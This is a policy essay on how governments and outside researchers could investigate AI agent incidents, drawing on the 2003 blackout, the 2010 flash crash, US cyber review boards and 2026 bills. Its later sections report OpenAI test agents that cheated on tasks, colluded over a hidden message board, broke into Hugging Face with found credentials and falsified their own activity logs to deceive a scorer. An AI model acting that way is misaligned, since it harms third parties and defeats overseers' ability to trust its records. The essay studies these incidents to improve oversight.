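On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power. The next day, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Jean Chrétien agreed to form a joint task force. The US energy secretary and Canada's natural resources minister led it, and its members included the heads of FERC and of both countries' nuclear regulators. Separate groups worked on the electricity system, nuclear plants and security. The task force published an interim account of the causes in November 2003 and a final report with 46 recommendations in April 2004.

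The investigators traced the collapse to FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio. At 2:14 pm the alarm software in its control room stopped working, and the operators did not notice. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees that the company had allowed to grow too tall. The operators did not realise they were losing lines, and they discounted outside callers who could see that something was wrong. FirstEnergy's technicians knew that some computers had failed but did not tell the operators that the alarms were down.

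The regional coordinator, which should have provided a second check, could not see the problem clearly either. One of its analysts had fixed an error in its grid model and then forgotten to turn automatic updates back on. Another important line failed just before 4:06, and the blackout spread across the region within minutes.

A single organisation would have had trouble producing an explanation like this. An inspector at FirstEnergy might have written a good report about trees, and a software engineer might have written one about alarms, but the task force connected the two and explained why the neighbouring organisations had failed to help.

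The investigators had to build their timeline from the records of many companies whose clocks did not agree. They recommended that the industry use recorders set to a common time. The same advice would be as useful to organisations that let agents act through one another's systems. In the hospital case, if the times in the vendor's and the utility's logs differed by even a few minutes, it could be hard to tell whether the agent had seen a warning before it made an offer.

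Finding the fault in the alarm software took longer than establishing that the alarms had failed. Engineers searched the code for weeks before they discovered that two processes had tried to change the same data at the same moment, which left the program stuck. The explanation depended heavily on General Electric, which had made the software. Its engineers could test the conventional program repeatedly until the fault reappeared, whereas a language model may act differently each time it reruns the same task.

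The task force's most important recommendation was to make reliability standards mandatory. At the time, the industry followed voluntary standards written by the North American Electric Reliability Council, the forerunner of today's NERC, so breaking them carried no federal penalty. Congress authorized mandatory standards in 2005, and the first took effect in June 2007, almost four years after the blackout.

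That success depended on organisations that outlived the task force. FERC and NERC wanted enforceable standards and had the staff to introduce them, and the two countries' energy departments published a progress report in 2006. Existing organisations could also take up recommendations to the utility in the hospital case, but not recommendations about who should approve an agent's permissions, because no agency is responsible for that subject.

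The inquiry also had a conflict of interest. NERC staff and industry volunteers did much of the technical work, although NERC had written the standards that failed to prevent the blackout. The final report still criticised those standards as unclear, which is some evidence that insiders can be candid when they work alongside outsiders. FERC had a less obvious interest, since its chairman was a member of the task force and it stood to gain new powers from the main recommendation. The recommendation seems to have been right anyway, but an agency that helps explain a failure will often favour a remedy that enlarges its own role.

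### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones Industrial Average was down nearly 1,000 points, and a few shares briefly traded for a penny. The crash fell under two regulators, because the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, which are contracts to trade something later at an agreed price, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees shares. Their staff published preliminary findings within two weeks and a joint report on 30 September.

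The report began its account with a program that a mutual fund company had used to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set it to aim for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The program finished in about 20 minutes, whereas the same company had once taken more than five hours to sell a similar number. Traders who dealt in both futures and shares spread the fall in futures prices to the stock market.

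The program was much simpler than an AI agent, but its failure resembles the hospital case. It had valid access and followed its instructions literally, but caused trouble because other companies' software reacted to it. The CFTC could see the futures trades and the SEC the share trades, so the agencies needed each other's records to show how the problem had spread.

The agencies' own powers also helped. In June 2010, well before the joint report came out, the SEC approved a trial of trading pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too sharply, which a safety board could only have recommended. Reconstructing the afternoon from many exchanges' records had been slow, and in 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to plan a single audit trail for orders and trades.

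The account of the cause was less secure. The exchange that handled the futures soon objected that the fund's orders had made up less than 9% of trading while the program was running. In April 2015, the Justice Department and the CFTC announced charges against Navinder Sarao, who traded from home in west London. They accused him of spoofing, which means misleading others about supply and demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. The CFTC argued that his large sell orders on 6 May 2010 had contributed to the imbalance that helped cause the crash.

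The joint report did not mention Sarao or spoofing. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement. Economists still disagree about how much his orders contributed to the fall. He turned off his main spoofing program a few minutes before the worst of it, and the fund's sale could have been dangerous even without his orders.

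Five months was long enough to produce a good account of how the markets had interacted, but not to identify everyone who had been influencing them. Any investigation can miss something, but after a temporary one ends, nobody has the job of going back. The CFTC returned to the subject because it was bringing a case against one man, and such cases focus on what the defendant did. The two agencies did not publish a revised joint account that weighed his orders against the fund's.

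The hospital case could easily require a similar correction. Suppose a task force concluded that the agent had postponed the payments on its own initiative, and two years later a prosecutor found that a supplier had hidden an instruction in an invoice. By then the bank examiner and the FERC investigator would be working on other things, and hospitals might have spent the time fixing the wrong weakness.

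### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board had a standing membership, but its members had other jobs and met to review one subject at a time. President Joe Biden ordered its creation in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security launched it in February 2022. The original 15 members included officials from the Pentagon, the Justice Department, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, and specialists from companies such as Google and Palo Alto Networks.

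This mix gave the board people who currently run large computer systems, whom most regulators lack. But the board could not fine companies or issue subpoenas. In 2023, the Biden administration asked Congress to establish the board in law and give it limited subpoena power, but Congress did not.

Its review of an intrusion into Microsoft Exchange Online shows how much a board can achieve without that power. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key created in 2016 and used it to forge the tokens that let users into their accounts. The State Department discovered the intrusion because it had paid for detailed logs that many other customers did not have.

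The board gathered information from 20 organisations and experts, including Microsoft, and published its report in April 2024. It concluded that the intrusion was preventable, that Microsoft had made a series of avoidable errors, and that the company's security culture needed an overhaul. Microsoft had suggested in September 2023 that the hackers probably took the key from a file saved after a software crash. The board learned that the company had not found any such file containing the key, and pressed it to correct the statement, which it did in March 2024. How the hackers got the key remained unknown.

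Microsoft had good reasons to cooperate. The federal government is one of its largest customers, several of the victims were federal agencies, and a public refusal would have looked terrible. Its president, Brad Smith, later told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. By contrast, the vendor in the hospital case might be a small company facing lawsuits over two deaths. Its lawyers could well advise it to give nothing to a board that relies on voluntary cooperation, and the board would then produce a much weaker report.

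Board members who worked for companies also had conflicts of interest. Heather Adkins, the board's deputy chair, was an executive at Google, which competes with Microsoft, so Dmitri Alperovitch served as acting deputy chair for this review. Recusal is reasonable in an industry with hundreds of firms, but it would be harder to apply to frontier AI, where only a handful of developers have comparable systems and nearly every expert works for one, used to, or competes with one.

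The officials on the board had conflicts of interest too. Biden ordered the board to begin with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian intelligence entered several federal agencies through a software supplier's updates. The board instead reviewed a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software. Officials said others had already studied SolarWinds closely. That may have been the real reason, but a SolarWinds review would also have required officials to examine why their own agencies had missed the intrusion, and nobody outside the government could force them to conduct one.

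In late 2024 the board began examining Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign that had penetrated major US telephone companies. On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, the acting homeland security secretary dismissed all members of the department's advisory committees, including the board's. The department said it did this to stop misusing resources. The board never published a report on Salt Typhoon.

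The loss is hard to judge because the review was at an early stage and the FBI and CISA were also investigating the campaign. But the dismissal required only a memo, whereas Congress would have to consent to closing the Chemical Safety Board.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The most prominent federal body for AI incidents is now the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that demanded disclosure after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it had no statutory authority or budget. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, the federal personnel director. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff.

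The task force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, which began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the members asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on three areas of risk: "model control and accountability"; cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; and biosecurity and dual-use applications. The members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

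Michael has the job most relevant to investigations. He is to build a system for AI developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. A jailbreak is a prompt or technique that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. Hoefer points out that the system's scope is broader than that of the voluntary guidance NIST, NSA and CISA published the day after the meeting, which deals mainly with agents that cross their limits without being instructed to. The guidance goes further on method, recommending that companies keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what an agent did, analyse the root causes and write a report afterwards. It also gives them channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the three agencies.

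A company that followed this advice would greatly help any later investigator, although no outside team is responsible for checking its conclusions. It is also unclear how much the public would learn. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported in September that the administration's framework for advanced models had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that a model caused before its release. The system Michael is building would inform officials, who could decide not to share the information.

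The task force has also changed its approach to companies that report late. In October its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". At a meeting on 12 November, its officials recommended that agencies ease their liability policies so that companies would disclose more, according to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a Chinese report on the same meeting, cites an anonymous official who said the task force suggested that agencies limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months or longer. The official said the old thresholds for acting after a cybersecurity incident might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing important information.

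Each position has merit, but changing from one to the other within a month is itself a problem. A developer's lawyers have to decide in the first days after an incident what to tell the government. They would reasonably want to know whether the agencies had accepted the recommendation and whether it would still apply when a case reached court. The task force cannot promise either, because it can only urge the agencies to hold back. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs would not be bound by the recommendation.

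According to Stan, Ferguson opened an FTC investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, over agents that escaped their test environments. He is also one of the four leaders of a task force that wants the companies to report voluntarily. He gives the group the access to legal powers that supporters of task forces hope for. But an engineer deciding how frankly to describe a failure may worry that one of the readers could use the description in an enforcement case.

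The group also has informal leverage. In September several developers signed a one-page safety accord with Trump, who has called it "morally binding," though it carries no penalties. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael promised to use executive tools, including export controls, against companies that do not cooperate with the government. Such a threat might well persuade a large developer to hand over its logs, but it would do little to a hospital group or a small vendor that sells only to American hospitals.

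The hospital case would probably not suit this task force. None of its four leaders runs a health, banking or electricity regulator, although its duties include dealing with critical infrastructure providers. The leaders have also been concentrating on frontier developers.

Independence is also in doubt. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (PBS News, 2026) that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had begun reporting informally to a White House office. The centre belongs to NIST and helped write the October guidance, so a task force would naturally look there for people who understand models. Informal reporting makes it harder for the centre's experts to show that they reached their conclusions independently, especially if an incident involved a company or policy that the White House had supported, though it does not mean that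 anyone has altered a finding.

As of mid-November, Michael was still developing the reporting protocols with the companies, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a summary by the software company Emergent. The group also has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*), and this political task could distract it. A group set up to find a policy that all these officials can accept may not be well suited to determining which of them should have acted earlier.

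### Bills in Congress

A bipartisan bill introduced in November would revive the idea of a review board. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reported on 18 November that the proposal came amid a series of technology outages. Lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for AI agents that federal agencies use, and closer coordination between CISA and technology providers.

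Having one board cover both subjects is sensible because nobody would have to decide at the start whether the hospital's agent had failed on its own or followed a planted instruction. But a wider remit would not have kept the Salt Typhoon review going or made a reluctant vendor hand over its files. To improve on the old board, a new law would have to include subpoena power and protect members from dismissal during an inquiry.

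Other bills concentrate on reporting. They differ in what the receiving office could do once it had learned of an incident.

| Bill | What companies would report | What the government could do next | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Jay Obernolte | "Critical safety incidents" involving frontier models | Pass reports to state attorneys general who opt in; license the organisations that assess developers, and revoke licences | Proposed in July; not law |
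| AI Incident Reporting Act, from Representative Nathaniel Moran | Dangerous incidents, within seven days of discovery | Tell Congress within 48 hours about the most serious threats | Introduced in June; not law |
| Secure AI Development Act, from Senator Mark Warner | Safety incidents, voluntarily | Track and process the reports | Introduced in July; not law |

Moran's bill is the simplest. PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026) describes three kinds of event that the bill covers: models trying to evade oversight, bypass safeguards or undermine their operators' control; unauthorised access to a model's weights; and threats to public safety, such as chemical or biological ones. Companies would report these to the Commerce Department. Moran called the bill an early-warning mechanism, and it mainly requires Commerce to pass the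 warning on. He hopes that a short bill on reporting alone will move faster than a broad one. That seems reasonable, but somebody in Congress would then have to decide whether to investigate with little information beyond the notice.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and require large developers to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Its list of such incidents is close to California's, and both set the threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

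California counts a loss of control, or theft of or tampering with a model's weights, only if someone dies or is injured. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, so it could cover a near miss. The two deaths in the hospital case are far below the threshold for catastrophic harm, so the case could qualify only as a loss of control. Because the bill does not define that term, the developer could raise the same objection as under California's law.

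The bill also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm. If the hospital case had involved 60 deaths, the developer could blame the distributor's billing software. Someone would then have to do most of an investigation, to establish how much the agent had contributed, before knowing whether the event counted under the bill.

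One part of the bill could produce a limited inquiry into causes as a side effect. Licensed outside organisations would assess the largest developers. The under secretary would have to revoke an organisation's licence if catastrophic risk from models it had verified turned out to be inadequately managed, unless the organisation had identified the weakness, had recommended adequate corrections and could show that the developer had failed to make them. To apply this rule after an incident, officials would have to work out what went wrong, what the assessor had known and what the developer had done about it. These questions are useful, but they concern only the developer and its assessor, so the inquiry would barely cover the hospital group's permissions.

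State attorneys general could also use the reports that Commerce sent them. They have their own enforcement powers and, unlike Commerce, deal with companies in every industry. In the hospital case, an attorney general might be the first official with both a copy of the developer's report and a reason to ask about the hospitals. But the investigation would focus on a possible violation of state law, and its findings might become public only in a settlement.

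Warner's proposal, the Secure AI Development Act, comes closest to creating a government body that would study incidents. The text published by the U.S. Senate (2026) would give the commerce secretary 90 days to set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within NIST. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the bill would also create a framework for testing frontier models before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting incidents. NIST would be well suited to the technical work because it is not a regulator, so companies fear it less, but this also means it could not require anyone to report. AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) listed no co-sponsors for the bill.

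All these bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. The next House may be more interested. At the December hearing, Democrats on the Oversight Committee promised to investigate AI companies and push for new rules in the new Congress, while Republicans mostly argued that agencies should make better use of existing law. The SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican announced in November, would add civil penalties and formal channels for companies to work with the government and outside researchers.

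Congress can also assemble temporary teams. Smalley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that a new House caucus with 26 founding members, seven of them Republicans, plans to respond to AI incidents by gathering developers, independent experts and officials to brief lawmakers. Unlike a caucus, a congressional committee can compel witnesses to attend, whether they come from a bank, a hospital or a software vendor. That would help in the hospital case. But committees have few technical staff, their members have elections to consider, and each member gets only a few minutes to question a witness at a hearing.

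### What a temporary team would need to finish the job

On the team proposed for the hospital case, nearly every member with useful powers would be examining a company it was supposed to be watching. The OCC supervises the bank, the state health department inspects the hospitals, and the state utility commission may have approved the scheme that let a customer sell ward cooling as spare load. An official who hid nothing might still prefer a report that covered the model at length and the scheme's rules only briefly.

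Leaving those agencies out would remove the conflict, but also most of the legal powers. It would be better to let them collect evidence in their own sectors and have a chair and a few experts from elsewhere analyze it. The NTSB already lets companies help collect evidence but not analyze it. No one was required to apply that rule to regulators in 2003 or 2010, and in 2010 the two regulators wrote the analysis themselves.

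Congress can give a temporary body legal protection. It created the 9/11 Commission by statute in November 2002, so no agency could have ended the commission's work with a memo. The commission had ten members from outside the government, a deadline and subpoena power. It subpoenaed the Federal Aviation Administration, the Pentagon and New York City when it thought they were withholding records, and it published its report in July 2004. After it closed, the former commissioners raised private money to check whether the government was following their recommendations, because the law had not given anyone else that job.

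A statute for one incident is also slow. Congress created the commission more than 14 months after the attacks, despite nearly 3,000 deaths and nationwide demands for answers. Two deaths in one hospital group would not produce an act of Congress. A general law could solve this by setting out the powers in advance, so that a president or governor only had to name the members and the incident. It would also have to name the agency that keeps the evidence and is responsible for the recommendations after the team disbands.

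Someone would still have to call the team together. The blackout and the flash crash were obvious at once, so leaders had only to decide who should investigate. Because the hospital case would not be obvious, the vendor might delete the agent's plan before any official saw the need for a team.

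## Outside researchers working inside the AI developer

Existing regulators, safety boards and task forces would struggle to investigate the agent's plan, which is step 2 of the hospital case. The bank's records can show that the agent moved 212 payments, but not whether it foresaw that a distributor would then stop delivering antibiotics. Some AI researchers argue that only people with access to the model, its reasoning and its training can explain conduct like this. They conclude that independent researchers should work inside the developer after a serious incident, and either lead the investigation or review it closely.

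Investigators would learn more from the reasoning the agent wrote at the time, and from running the same model on the same task hundreds of times with small changes, than from asking it to explain itself. A model can give a plausible explanation that has little to do with why it acted. If the agent in these reruns stopped counting ward cooling as spare load once the savings target fell from $3 million to $1 million, that would suggest the size of the target had pushed it into taking risks with patients. If it made the same offer whatever the target, investigators might look at how the vendor had described the building controls to it. Anyone can run a commercial model until its developer retires it, but usually only the developer can show outsiders the full chain of thought or the training data.

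### What METR asked for

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, set out its proposal on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's May 2026 report on models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

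METR first wants investigators to establish what the agents did, which models took part, which safeguards were active and how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident. Investigators would also ask whether the agents deceived people or colluded with each other, and whether the agents would have done something worse in different circumstances. A bank examiner would probably not think of that last question, but other hospitals using the same model would badly want the answer.

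METR also wants investigators to look for the root cause. They would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it had emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause or only the symptom.

To answer all these questions, outside researchers would need to run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests ablation tests, in which the developer removes part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

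METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate homeland security subcommittee on 30 September that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what AI systems had actually done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). His written testimony covered the Hugging Face break-in, patterns across the industry and ways to anticipate future incidents. The subcommittee's chairman said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to appear (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The senators therefore heard about OpenAI's agents from Painter, and OpenAI had chosen to let METR's researchers in.

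### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

Those researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest example so far of this kind of investigation. It describes six days on OpenAI's premises. The original plan was for two days at the end of July. After the researchers pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back for two more days in early August and another two in mid-August. They published on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack ended.

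The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, did OpenAI use them internally or only for testing, and did it intend them all for production?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the agents' key actions, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did different instances of the models collaborate significantly?
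7. Did the test they were taking contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question, and the other six resemble ones METR had proposed in July. But the agreement left out three of METR's most important subjects: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done anything more harmful, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned fixes.

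OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. It chose the first date because a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems that day, and the second because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. These dates are sensible for a report on Hugging Face, but they leave out related events before and after. OpenAI has said that its agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise its infrastructure after 13 July.

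| What METR asked for in July | What the researchers had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5% of the agents, but not the research model that made up the rest |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers |
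| Searches of the training data, and possibly ablation tests | Neither, because the agreement excluded training |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

The most serious gap was that the outside team could not use the research model. OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and restricted the model after the incident, so its own researchers could not use it either. Although that is a reasonable way to contain a dangerous system, it meant the team could read what most of the agents had done but could not test what they would do in different circumstances. It might have been better to keep a copy on an isolated computer for investigators.

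METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 worth of free AI use to analyse the evidence. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. OpenAI raised METR's limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute and turned off safety filters that had interfered with reading transcripts full of hacking. An investigator who obtained the same transcripts by court order, without this help, would have found them much harder to use.

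### What the agents did

OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test that asks a model to exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software. An estimated 30 to 40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way, though this was not deliberate. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files over roughly five days.

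Many of these agents set out to cheat on tasks they could not complete. They quickly worked out how to produce the right answers, but they had read the research paper behind the test and expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the answers, so they began looking for a way to deceive it. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet. The next day, hundreds of others abandoned what they were doing to join an attack on the company. About 700 agents eventually took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began.

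In fact, OpenAI was not running the check that the agents feared. They could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

The agents' reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined partly because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and partly because they tended to help other agents. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and the researchers could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

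This account corrected the earlier explanation of why the agents broke in. After OpenAI's first disclosure, The Decoder reported that they had done so to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed more interested in learning how the scorer worked. Securing the answers would help prevent theft, but the transcripts suggest that a company should also avoid giving agents impossible tasks and tell them more clearly how it will score them. Hugging Face could not have discovered the agents' motive from its own server records, which showed only what they took.

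The investigators also had a promising lead that they could not follow. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why so many followed instructions from strangers on a message board. Checking this would have required examining the training, which was out of scope. The Hugging Face investigation is therefore good evidence that outsiders with access can reconstruct an agent's reasoning within weeks, but much weaker evidence that they can find the root cause.

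Some of the evidence had disappeared before the researchers arrived. On 4 July the agents' heavy use of the internal system hosting their messages caused an outage, and OpenAI's security staff began investigating the next day. On 6 July the company replaced the system with a fresh copy, which by its account erased the earlier messages, and on 7 July it allowed the experiments to restart. The researchers saw only one transcript from before the replacement and had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps from the days just before the restart. The company was trying to repair a system and may not have realised how much the old messages would matter.

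### Falsified records

Two of the problems the researchers ran into would trouble any future investigator. The first is that agents had falsified some of the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent had made the record show one action while the computer carried out another. In the reasoning the researchers read, the agents were preparing to fool a scorer they imagined, not a human investigator.

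All the falsifications the team found were small tests and easy to recognise. For example, one agent made a harmless command appear to return a word that the command could not have produced. The team looked for larger or subtler cases and found none, but its automated search had missed some of the obvious ones. A successful falsification might also leave no evidence. The researchers thought they would probably have seen some intermediate attempts if agents had managed anything much more ambitious. That inference is reasonable, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether a company was liable for two deaths.

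The message board had a similar weakness because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained the permissions needed to alter it. The researchers thought it unlikely that any had done so, since the attempts they saw had failed and the agents had little reason to try.

An investigator therefore cannot trust an activity log as much as an aircraft's flight recorder, which a pilot would have great difficulty rewriting in the air. In the hospital case, the log might show that the agent queried the building controls about whether the wards could do without cooling and received a yes. Before blaming the controls, investigators would need to find the same answer in the controls' own records, which the agent could not have edited. The Tempe investigators similarly compared the test car operator's account with her streaming history.

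The agents made little apparent effort to change their chain of thought, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. The researchers were not sure why. This lack of effort made the reasoning text especially valuable in this case, but later agents may be more careful.

### A participant as the analyst

The second problem is that the researchers could not read the evidence themselves. They had six days on site and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they had to delegate most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack.

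The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages of findings. They made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under an innocent description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first analysis agent might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

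The researchers saw no specific sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. They also worried that reading about agents helping one another might make the model more inclined to help other agents. They thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but no team of people could have read the material in the time available.

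Anthropic faced the same difficulty when it used Claude to look for intrusions by Claude models. Using a different developer's model would compromise the analysis less, but OpenAI might reasonably refuse to send its unreleased model's reasoning to a competitor. Investigators could instead run a freely downloadable model on their own computers, though it would be less capable. They could also have two unrelated models analyse the same transcripts, then read the passages where the analyses differed. Investigators would need to prepare for any of these options before an incident, and that would probably take a permanent organisation.

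### Whether the investigation was independent

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except a high-level description of its scope and terms. The company limited direct quotations from the agents' chain of thought to 30; the researchers' private report had more than 100. It also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. The researchers wrote that OpenAI had not redacted anything important to their conclusions, except in places they marked in the text.

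Critics objected to the arrangement itself. Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, said that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent". They wanted a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and could also work with groups such as METR. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, argued that the public knew about the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026).

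Wijk and colleagues addressed some of this in advance. They described early access for outsiders as very valuable and called the exercise an "excellent precedent" for investigating incidents of this kind. OpenAI had let them in while its own investigation was still under way, answered their questions and given them more data on request. They acknowledged that they did not want to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders, and that this had affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

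Each side has a good point. The Chemical Safety Board spent years in court over its subpoenas to Transocean, and an agent's logs might not have survived a wait that long. The published report is also unflattering to OpenAI, describing hundreds of the company's agents knowingly attacking another business. One company's openness can also encourage another's. Anthropic wrote in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted it to search its own records.

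But the next developer to have a serious incident could cite this precedent to give outsiders only six days and a short list of questions, and to keep a right to redact. A developer with more to hide could refuse access. METR would have little leverage in such a negotiation because, as the researchers wrote, its work depends on good relationships with the companies. The scope probably limited the findings more than the redactions did, so letting investigators extend the dates and questions as they learned more would have helped more than allowing more quotations.

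METR would still be needed if a government body had compulsory powers. That body could decide what the investigation covered and order the developer to keep its records, while outside researchers supplied the expertise. The company under investigation would no longer choose the questions, but some of the critics' concerns would remain, since officials can also limit an inquiry that might embarrass them.

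### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Any investigation inside a company also depends on whether employees feel able to speak. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an internal investigation had found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

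The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had made other staff less willing to disagree openly about safety.

The three may have broken a legitimate rule. A developer has to protect its models and its customers' data, and an invitation to METR does not entitle every employee to share whatever they like. But the effect on other employees does not depend entirely on whether the three broke a rule. Wijk and colleagues relied on conversations with nine OpenAI researchers to understand how the company had assembled their data. After October, a researcher in that position might answer only the question asked, without mentioning a more important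 one.

METR cannot protect an employee whom a developer punishes for talking to investigators. An American law could forbid developers from punishing staff who answer an official investigator's questions. Without such a law, a written agreement made before the investigation could at least state what employees may share and with whom. The agreement would also help the developer, which could point to a clear rule if an employee broke it.

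### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic went further than OpenAI in October by giving outsiders access before any particular incident. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic said evaluators needed expertise in frontier models and should not hold shares in the company they were assessing. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

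Having outside researchers work inside the developer could solve some of the practical problems that slowed the work at OpenAI. They would already know where the company kept its logs and which employee to ask about them. They might also notice an incident that the company had overlooked. But people who spend months with a company's staff can start to see problems as the staff do. Bank regulators have the same worry about the examiners they station inside large banks.

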